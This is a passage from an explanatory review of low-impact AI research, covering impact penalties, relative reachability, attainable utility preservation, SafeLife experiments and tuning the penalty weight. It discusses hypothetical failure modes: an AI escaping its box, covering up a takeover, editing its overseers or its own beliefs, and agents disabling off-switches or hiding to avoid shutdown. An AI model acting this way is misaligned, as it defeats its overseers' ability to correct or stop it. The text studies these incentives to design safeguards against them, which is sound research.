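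The facts in F also need to be chosen carefully. The formula takes the maximum over every selection of facts, so a single selection can make an action count as high impact. Suppose F contains the facts that the election is tied and that the last voter will decide according to breakfast. Given those facts, learning that the AI is on, and is therefore serving apricots, greatly changes the expected result, so the breakfast counts as high impact after all. A large enough F would do the same for sneezes and hurricanes, and the paper gives no rule for keeping such facts out.

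### Looking for traces in the future

Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure avoids both lists. They imagine someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record remains. If nobody can now tell whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

*Reduced impact AI* turns this into a test. It takes a slice of the universe fifty years from now, perhaps a metre thick, so that nothing can get from the present to a point sixty years ahead without crossing it. The data from the slice give the position and velocity of every particle in it, with a little noise. A hypothetical reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory judges whether the AI ever ran by comparing how probable the data are if it ran with how probable they are if it didn't. A ratio close to 1 means that the AI left no trace, apart from any message the designers have exempted.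 The real AI cannot carry out this analysis, but it can estimate what the hypothetical reasoner would conclude. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) describes a more concrete version that he worked out with Yudkowsky, which uses two computers in similarly shielded rooms.

A reasoner with all the data might always find some trace. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask how much of the data it would need. They give it a randomly chosen proportion ρ and set

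R = the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio, in either direction, is greater than 10

A takeover would leave traces everywhere, so the reasoner could detect it from a tiny sample, but it might need to see nearly everything before detecting a careful AI. As written, R therefore goes up as impact goes down, so the formula U = u − μR would reward the takeover and penalise the careful AI.

Designers would have to invert R before using it as a penalty, and neither of the two simplest ways is satisfactory. With 1 − ρ, a harmless but well-documented action that shows up in 1% of the data gets a penalty of 0.99, almost as much as a takeover. With 1/ρ, the two penalties are far apart, but the penalty grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. An agent with such a penalty would spend all its effort reducing tiny chances of a huge penalty. Yudkowsky was alarmed when he once saw a penalty with this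 kind of denominator on a whiteboard.

One commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to produce all the art and engineering of those decades, along with human societies that falsely remembered living through them. It would also have to replace the light that had already travelled out into space. It could catch the light with mirrors around the solar system, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong would make this harder by using more precise data further from Earth and by extending the slice to cover the whole period from year 50 to year 60.

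This is a good answer to the cover-up, but some harms leave no trace to begin with. The same commenter noted that the AI could simulate people without restriction. The forgotten Londoner may also have been murdered, a serious harm that would not change the data.

### Comparing the shapes of two forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein's most abstract measure compares a forecast of the future without a powerful AI to a forecast with one. It compares their means, variances, peaks and similar features, without matching up particular worlds. The forecast without the AI is spread widely because the future could go in many directions. An unconstrained AI would probably bring about whatever future it aims for, so the forecast with it has a sharp peak.

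The shape of a forecast doesn't show which worlds are likely. A 70% chance of prosperity and a 30% chance of ruin has the same shape as the reverse. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI might produce a forecast that is formally similar to the baseline but in practice concentrated on worlds optimised for u. Comparing shapes also fails when an AI predicts very well, because its forecast will have a sharp peak whether or not it acts.

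They also consider using a divergence, which is a number for how much one probability distribution differs from another. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

If some world is possible under P but impossible under Q, the fraction has a zero denominator and the sum is infinite. Here, every world in which the AI stays off is possible given ¬X and impossible given X. The divergence is therefore infinite even if the AI switches on and does nothing, so it can't rank one action above another.

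Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a bounded divergence but leave open whether one would work. A bound keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty may still be the same for every action. When two distributions have no worlds in common, their total variation distance is always 1, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of Kullback–Leibler, is at its maximum.

Some bounded divergences still vary when the two distributions have no worlds in common. One is the sum of squared differences, which belongs to the Bregman family that Armstrong and Levinstein mention. It is 0.002 if the AI replaces 1,000 equally likely worlds with 1,000 others, and 1.001 if it replaces them all with one new world. But it mostly penalises making the future predictable, so it would barely penalise an AI that replaced every possible future with something equally varied. Designers could prevent the overlap problem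 by removing X from the description of each world before comparing, but they would then have to decide what else to leave out, which is coarse graining again.

### Butterfly effects and the incentive to cancel them

In a comment on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that a penalty based on coarse graining would lead an AI to seize power. The AI's existence disturbs the world through butterfly effects. If those disturbances count as impact, the AI can reduce its penalty by using nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI an enormous penalty to minimise was an obvious way to make it exert "lots and lots of power".

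Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was also pessimistic about the proposal but didn't think this objection worked. He was the commenter who pointed out that, with u capped at 1, such a plan would not be worth its penalty. He added that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. The AI may know that moving electrons around its circuits will alter the weather, but it doesn't know how, so it gives a hurricane in Florida about the same probability whichever way the electrons move and has nothing to cancel.

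Yudkowsky replied with a story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle answers "YES" when asked whether a program halts, and seeing the word makes a researcher sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

Christiano answered with a simplified model in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event changes the outcome, so the sneeze does matter. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze. Even if the oracle is 90% sure about each of twenty other events, the sneeze changes the chance of a hurricane by only about one percentage point. With a hundred others, the change is about two in ten billion. Christiano's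 reply seems right for real weather, which depends on far more events.

The commenter Wedrifid then offered a case that doesn't depend on chaos. Showing that the program halts proves a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The oracle can foresee that its answer will greatly change the world. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because it would show the researchers how significant the answer is. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and offered a similar case, in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to leave their partner and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. The AI's beliefs include these effects, so the earlier point about beliefs doesn't resolve either case.

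Christiano's remaining defence was to count only impact on the world outside a sealed box over the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read once the hour is up, so the penalty doesn't cover the answer's consequences. Yudkowsky asked whether this added anything to an AI that cares only about the next hour, gives a short answer and is then blown up. Christiano said that the penalty also discourages the AI from breaking out within the hour to seize its own reward signal. But he conceded that the AI could still choose a malicious answer, and he doubted Armstrong's larger hope that a notion of low impact could let an AI do useful tasks.

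Christiano's argument from a bounded u also works only if the nanotechnology itself reliably adds at least 1 to R, as he said, so at least one of the listed variables has to reflect it. Otherwise the AI could complete its task and then cancel every change in the listed variables, keeping u close to 1 and R close to 0, which is better than doing nothing. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* thought there might be no setting of the penalty that achieves this. A penalty mild enough to let the AI make one useful object might also permit a well-hidden takeover, while one strict enough to prevent the takeover might prevent the object too. Armstrong answered that the AI itself could tell that it had taken over, so the takeover would show up in R. The commenter replied that the AI could accept that as long as R stayed below 1.

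Armstrong also argued that if the AI turned out to be able to predict chaotic effects after all, every action would carry a larger penalty and the AI would be more likely to do nothing, which he called "a great security feature". Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected an AI whose every action has the maximum penalty to behave as if it had no penalty. The outcome depends on the penalty for doing nothing. If doing nothing has an R of zero, the AI will prefer it to anything with a large enough penalty. If doing nothing also gets the maximum, the penalty is the same for every option and doesn't constrain the AI.

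Armstrong's 2012 and 2015 designs use different baselines. In the 2012 version, one AI writes a program for another, and the baseline is a world in which a random event erases the program. If the program is empty, the two worlds are almost identical because only the random event differs. In the 2015 version, the AI is off in the baseline, but an idle AI still runs and gives off heat. An AI that could trace every consequence of that heat would give both idleness and action the maximum penalty, so the safeguard would fail for the most capable AI.

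Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives more examples of what it calls stasis incentives, where an AI can limit its measured impact by holding the world still. The AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and its penalty is the expected distance from what would have happened if it had done nothing. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as though it had done nothing. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Or it might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

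Christiano's point about beliefs works well for the weather-control case. The AI can't predict how it will alter the weather, so it has no predictable effect to cancel, and controlling the weather would itself be a large and predictable change. The point works less well for the programmers, because the AI can predict how they will react to a cure for cancer and can remove that difference by editing them. Whether this lowers the AI's penalty depends on whether the measure also counts the editing.

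Yudkowsky also worries that a penalty for foreseeable effects confuses the AI's knowledge with the world. Such a penalty might allow the AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A variable for the total number of deaths would catch this case, since the AI could predict the total without knowing who would die. But the AI might still lower its penalty by choosing not to find out what its plans would do.

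Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI might also change the beliefs directly, because it calculates R with its own probability estimates and could modify the part of itself that produces them. If it came to believe that nothing it did made any difference, R would be zero for every plan. An AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to keep that commitment, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to alter these beliefs is stronger than the familiar incentive for an agent to tamper with its reward signal, because a false model of its impact would also help the agent pursue its goals in the real world.

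## Measuring changes in what an agent can reach or achieve

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures all compare one forecast of the world with another, so somebody has to decide which differences count. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tried comparing what the agent can still do. Suppose a robot that can only push moves a crate across a floor. It can push the crate back later if it leaves it in the open, but not if it leaves it in a corner. The crate has moved about as far in both cases, so a count of differences gives similar scores. But with the crate in the corner, the robot can never again reach any arrangement of the room in which the crate is somewhere else.

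Researchers have given two reasons for caring about options. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do another task in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. Turner and colleagues were concerned about designers' mistakes. Designers who give a factory robot the wrong reward can correct it, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment.

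### States, actions and Q-values

Both groups use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a set of states, such as "robot by the door, vase whole". At each step the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives the agent a numerical reward at each step. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

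The Q-value Q(s, a) is the best total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a coin worth 10 points lies three steps away. Stepping towards the coin has a Q-value of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Waiting one turn delays the coin to the fourth turn, which gives 6.56, and stepping in the wrong direction delays it to the fifth, which gives 5.90. The value of a state is the Q-value of the best action there.

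A designer can also compute Q-values for a goal that the agent will never pursue. If an action reduces the Q-value of "collect the coin" from 7.29 to 0, it has put the coin out of the agent's reach.

### Why irreversibility is too crude

The simplest penalty of this kind measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is γ raised to the number of steps on the quickest route, or 0 if there is no route. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter and reachability is the chance of ever getting there. The penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state.

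This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. If the task itself requires an irreversible action, the penalty no longer discourages further damage once the agent has taken that action. For example, a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it receives no extra penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

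Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so both get the full penalty. Agents with this penalty took the shortest route under all three baselines, even with the best of the eight penalty weights tried.

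### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' solution was to compare the reachability of every state, and not just the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x in the set of states S, the formula takes the reachability of x from the baseline and subtracts the reachability of x from the agent's actual state. Negative results count as zero. Relative reachability is the average of these losses over all |S| states.

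Suppose a room contains a robot and a vase. The robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. The robot can cross the room in one step, and it can knock the vase over in one step from either side, but it can't mend the vase. It starts on the left with the vase whole, and γ is 1.

| State | Reachability if the robot does nothing | After crossing the room | After breaking the vase |
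|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | – | 0 | 0.5 |

Crossing the room incurs no penalty because the robot can cross back. Breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

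The formula counts only losses because an agent that clears a path or unlocks a door has taken nothing away. It discards gains state by state before averaging, so they can't cancel losses. When the robot in the example crosses to the right, the two left-hand states become one step further away and the two right-hand states one step closer. With γ set to 0.99, the gains and losses are equal, so a plain average would be zero, but relative reachability gives a penalty of about 0.005 for the losses.

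The same feature distinguishes relative reachability from empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. The agent can no longer reach some states but can now reach others, so its empowerment may not have changed. Relative reachability still counts the states with an intact vase as lost.

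Once an agent has done a lot of damage, the measure adds very little penalty for doing more. Suppose the room has n vases, each whole or broken. Breaking one removes half of the states, breaking a second removes half of the remainder, and so on. The penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is larger than for breaking one, as the measure's designers wanted, but hardly larger than for breaking ten. This happens because every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more, and learning those weights from human feedback.

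### Rewarding the agent for possible future tasks

In 2020 the group derived almost the same measure from a simple assumption about what happens after the task. Krakovna and colleagues suppose that the current task may end at any step, with probability 1 − γ, and that a new one then begins in whatever state the agent has left the world. The new task is to reach some goal state, chosen at random, for a reward of 1. The agent gets an extra reward for how well it could do:

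extra reward = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is the value of the current state for that task, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 if the current task has finished and 1 − γ if it hasn't. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward for every future task that needs an intact vase.

To prevent interference, the method adds an imaginary second agent, which has followed the baseline so far. Both agents head for the goal state, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The real agent therefore gains nothing from being able to complete a task that the baseline would have made impossible, or from reaching the goal sooner than the imaginary agent.

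In a world without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is five steps from the baseline state but eight from the agent. The future-task reward is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁸, or 0.16. They add up to 0.59, which depends only on the baseline, so any increase in the reward reduces the penalty by the same amount. The 2020 paper calls the earlier penalties "somewhat ad-hoc", and it is more useful as a justification for them than as a new measure.

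Side effects per episode were counted in four small worlds. Two were versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent has to collect coins and can trap boxes against the walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, computed exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
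| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start worked only in the vase world, the one task that required nothing irreversible. In the Sokoban worlds, coins disappear when collected, so the agent lost that reward however it moved the boxes and had no reason to be careful with them. The future-task method did much better, but its exact version failed with as few as three boxes, and the agent using the neural network that replaced it still trapped about one box per episode.

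### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each auxiliary goal is a reward function of its own. The agent never pursues these goals, but it pays for changing how well it could:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for goal i. The size of these numbers is arbitrary, because multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten leaves the goals the same but makes the penalty ten times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

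Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

The agent's reward for an action is its task reward minus the penalty weight μ times Penalty/Scale. The scaling also helps with the room full of vases. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each of the states, every vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so each one adds a scaled penalty of 0.5.

The idea depends on seemingly unrelated abilities being linked. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although hiking has nothing to do with flying. If most goals are linked in this way, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which nobody has managed to write down.

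Suppose a robot in a workshop has to fetch a tool. Its auxiliary goals are to paint a wall, put flowers in a vase and assemble widgets. The Q-values in the table are invented, each plan counts as a single action, and μ is 1.

| Plan | Paint | Flowers | Widgets | Penalty/Scale | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.885 |
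| Knock the vase over on the way | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Take over the other machines | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scale is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20. Knocking the vase over changes one Q-value by 6, which gives 6/20 = 0.3. Taking over the machines raises all three Q-values, by 2, 2 and 6, which gives 10/20 = 0.5. The robot does best by walking round the vase. If only losses counted, taking over the machines would carry no penalty and the robot would choose it, for a total of 1.

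### Should an agent pay for gaining power?

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable because it could do so by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot's operators will switch it off if it does nothing. A robot that is off can't paint, arrange flowers or assemble widgets, so the Q-value of doing nothing is close to zero for every task. Hiding from the operators raises all of these values. A penalty on losses alone ignores this increase, whereas AUP penalises it heavily. AUP also discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, because that would be a large loss.

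Relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not penalise an agent for gaining power. But designers can make either relative reachability or AUP count only losses or all changes, and relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state. Krakovna and colleagues tried these combinations in a world with an off-switch, using inaction from the start as the baseline. With either measure, the agent disabled the switch when only losses counted but not when all changes counted.

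Naiff and Goel think that power undermines relative reachability more generally. A powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still be able to reach other states. If it can rebuild any vase in a moment, it gets almost no penalty for breaking one, and the measure does nothing to stop it from acquiring that ability. AUP does discourage this, at least when the power belongs to the agent itself and not to a helper it has built.

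Penalising gains can hold back desirable changes more than penalising losses does, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The asteroid is an extreme example. If the AI does nothing, the asteroid hits and the AI can achieve almost nothing afterwards. Deflecting it would therefore be an enormous gain in ability, and since the scale is close to zero, the scaled penalty would be enormous too. Relative reachability would penalise the deflection far less, because the agent would lose access only to the ruined worlds that the impact would have produced. Unless designers exempt the deflection, penalising gains to stop an AI from seizing power would also discourage it from saving the planet.

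### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. In Correction, it can disable its off-switch. In Offset, it can put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. In Interference, it can stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The experimenters subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this penalty.

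The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes, mostly by moving at random. The main version of AUP could then look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The experimenters also ran an ablation study, changing one part of the design at a time to find out what each part contributed.

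| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
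| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The relative reachability agent differed from AUP in that it used states instead of random goals, counted only losses, and took inaction from the start as its baseline. It failed Correction because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce reachability, and AUP failed that test too when it counted only losses. It failed Offset because of its baseline, and AUP with the same baseline also failed. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes. The table is therefore good evidence for those two choices, but no evidence for preferring random goals to a list of states.

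Passing the Correction test also meant failing the task, because the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The best outcome was to let the operators shut it down first. Reaching the goal also ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing the task therefore always incurred the full scaled penalty, and with μ above 1 the agent never finished.

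The most surprising result was that AUP needed only about five random goals in Options. If the Q-values for different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw a huge number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects", so the result supports the idea that abilities are linked. But the grid world's states describe little besides the agent and the crate, because its designers left everything else out, and random goals over those states are bound to involve the crate. If the states also recorded the position of every air molecule, most random goals would be about air. Designers therefore still face Armstrong and Levinstein's problem of choosing the variables when they decide what the states describe.

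### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP from worlds with dozens of states to one with billions. It used SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around, creating and destroying cells. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close, because cells next to it cannot appear or die.

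The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect its reward. The experimenters measured side effects by how far the final green patterns differed from those that would have developed without the agent.

There were too many states for the experimenters to assign a random reward to each one. Instead, they had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each picture of the game into a single number, which served as the reward for one auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this goal and another 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

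| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The study also tested an agent penalised by the number of cells that differed from their starting values. In the three tasks without random yellow cells, this agent caused fewer side effects than AUP in two but earned less reward in all three. Turner and colleagues point out that in a static level, this number is almost the same as the score they used to measure side effects. When yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

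AUP left the agent freer to act because it penalises easily undone changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). In SafeLife γ was 0.97, so a goal's value could be as high as about 33, but a change that takes two steps to undo would alter that value by less than 2. The agent could therefore move crates out of its way and put them back later.

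Some of the results are hard to explain. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. A different random goal, made without the trained network, did little in most tasks but removed 48% of side effects when yellow cells appeared at random. The AUP agent also learned some tasks faster than the agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, in which case part of the benefit did not come from measuring impact. They also did not know what the single number from the network represented. The study shows that AUP can work in a large, chaotic simulation, but it does little to help designers predict when it will.

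### What others have built on these measures

Later researchers have mostly used AUP as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of it in an agent that is meant to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have low impact, and do the task. The goals' weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for failure at a higher-priority goal.

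Nayebi's agent can't observe the state of the world directly, so its penalty is calculated from its beliefs about that state. Each auxiliary utility scores states between 0 and 1. The agent computes each utility's expected score before and after an action, and the penalty is the average absolute difference. For example, if one utility scores 1 when the off-switch works and 0 otherwise, an action that lowers the probability of the switch working from 0.99 to 0.60 changes that utility's expected score by 0.39.

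This differs from the 2019 version in two ways. It scores the state itself, whereas AUP scores the best the agent could do from that state, so it is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of expected utilities than to a comparison of Q-values. It also assumes that the world stays exactly as it is if the agent does nothing, so the penalty may include changes that would have happened anyway.

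Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game satisfies all five goals in order, and bounds the chance of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. The proofs hold for any choice of auxiliary utilities, so they don't help designers choose which ones to use. In the one-round game, the agent can act, wait for approval or shut down. The top goal already makes it wait, so the theorem doesn't show much about how well the low-impact goal would work alone. Nayebi suggests computing the penalty from a language model's internal representations, and says that this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and extending the penalty to robots and code generation is unfinished.

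Other work keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for instance, uses scores from weaker AI overseers and tests the result on coding agents.

Interest in reversibility has revived in research on language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as an earlier approach to the problem, along with a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order in which observations occur to learn which actions are irreversible.

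*POLAR* (2026) uses written annotations of how tools relate to each other instead of learning. If another tool exactly reverses a call, the call scores the full weight of that annotation, w. If another tool only partly makes up for the call, the score is w × (1 − loss), so a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 give 0.72. A call that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0. This is practical for a customer-service agent with a fixed set of tools. But like plain irreversibility, the score for a single call doesn't reflect the size of an irreversible effect, so an email to one customer and an email to all of them would both score 0. As with Chen's list of defaults, somebody also has to write the annotations for every tool.

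### Computing the measure and choosing the goals

Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states. A room with a hundred vases has about 10³⁰ states, so about 10⁶⁰ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact version is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world and suggest using a set of representative states. AUP needs less computation because it uses only one set of Q-values for each goal. However, the agent has to learn those values, which took a million steps of practice for a single goal in SafeLife. A real robot that practised arbitrary goals for a million steps would cause many side effects before the penalty took effect.

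The gridworld experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to compute what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Naiff and Goel stress that no agent will have one for the real world. An agent will have to predict both its own effects and the baseline with an imperfect model, and what it classes as low impact may drift away from what people do as the model changes. They found little research on this problem and consider it as important as choosing the baseline or the measure.

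Designers also have to choose the states or goals. Lindner and colleagues point out that AUP and the future tasks method still require someone to specify which tasks the agent might want to do later. Weighting all states equally avoids this choice in a grid world, but elsewhere it gives equal weight to states that nobody cares about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, which would make the measure depend on people's preferences, although it was meant to work without them.

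Even with a good set of goals, both AUP and future tasks would protect only what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection. A robot that moves a wheelchair to the far side of a room can fetch it back in a few steps, so it receives almost no penalty, even though the person who needs the wheelchair can no longer leave the bed.

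## Setting the weight of the penalty

Designers who have a baseline and a measure of change still have to choose the weight μ in U = u − μR. If μ is too high, the AI does nothing, and if it is too low, the AI may accept a large impact for a small gain in its task. The weight also has to convert between units, as Lindner and colleagues point out, because a task reward in points and a penalty in changed probabilities have no common scale. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as how much the designers suspect they got the task reward wrong. This suggests that designers with more doubt should set a higher weight, but not how high to set it.

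The obvious way for designers to set μ is to start with it so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something that increases u. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this procedure but don't think it is especially safe, because the range of safe and useful settings may be tiny or may not exist.

### Why the dial may skip the safe range

Suppose an AI has only three plans, with invented scores. The last three columns give the total U for different values of μ.

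| Plan | u | R | μ = 1 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The modest plan beats doing nothing when μ is below 0.6. It beats the drastic plan when μ is above 0.2, because the drastic plan produces 0.4 more u but also 2 more units of R. The AI therefore chooses the modest plan only when μ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

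The designers don't know these numbers. If they divide μ by ten each time, they will try 10, 1 and 0.1, and the AI will go straight from doing nothing to the drastic plan. Smaller steps would work here, but Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a case where nothing happens for a million steps and the next step skips the whole safe range. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size, and that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

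In other cases there is no safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even the news that the AI has done something can have a large impact. Suppose being noticed raises the modest plan's R from 1 to 2. The modest plan now beats doing nothing only when μ is below 0.3, and beats the drastic plan only when μ is above 0.4, so the AI won't choose it at any value of μ. However gradually the designers lower μ, the AI does nothing until μ falls below 1/3 and then chooses the drastic plan.

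This version assumes that being noticed adds nothing to the drastic plan's R, perhaps because that plan would already change everything the news could change. If being noticed added 1 to both plans' R, the modest plan would still score highest at weights between 0.2 and 0.3, and this range would disappear only if being noticed added 2 to both. In general, a weight can select the modest plan only if that plan yields more u per unit of R than the drastic plan. The objection is therefore strongest for small, useful tasks that attract a lot of attention.

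Naiff and Goel also warn that designers may not realise they have left the safe range. The AI may foresee long-term effects of its plan that people can't, so a drastic plan could look modest at first.

The weight also cannot correct a measure that compares plans wrongly. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste. One reaction might produce a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless oxygen. The toxic reaction gets the smaller penalty, so raising μ pushes the AI further towards it, until μ is so high that the AI shuts the plant down.

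### Tuning in simulations

Experiments in simple worlds make tuning the weight look more practical. In gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that they could apparently lower the weight until the agent became effective, which reduced the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't cautious enough. Krakovna and colleagues tried a set of weights in each environment and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. But the researchers already knew which side effects to look for, and a broken vase in a simulation does no harm. The designers of a powerful AI can't try a weight that is too low and then start again.

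*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game that Turner's group later used, tested several weights on a penalty for departing from the starting state. The penalty almost always made the agent worse at its task, and even in this simulation no weight was clearly the best compromise. In levels where yellow patterns kept appearing at random, the penalty also made the agent less safe, because the agent destroyed the new patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state. A very high μ is therefore a safe place to start only if doing nothing carries no penalty. If the penalty is measured from the starting state and the world changes on its own, a higher weight gives the agent more reason to interfere.

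### A weight or a budget

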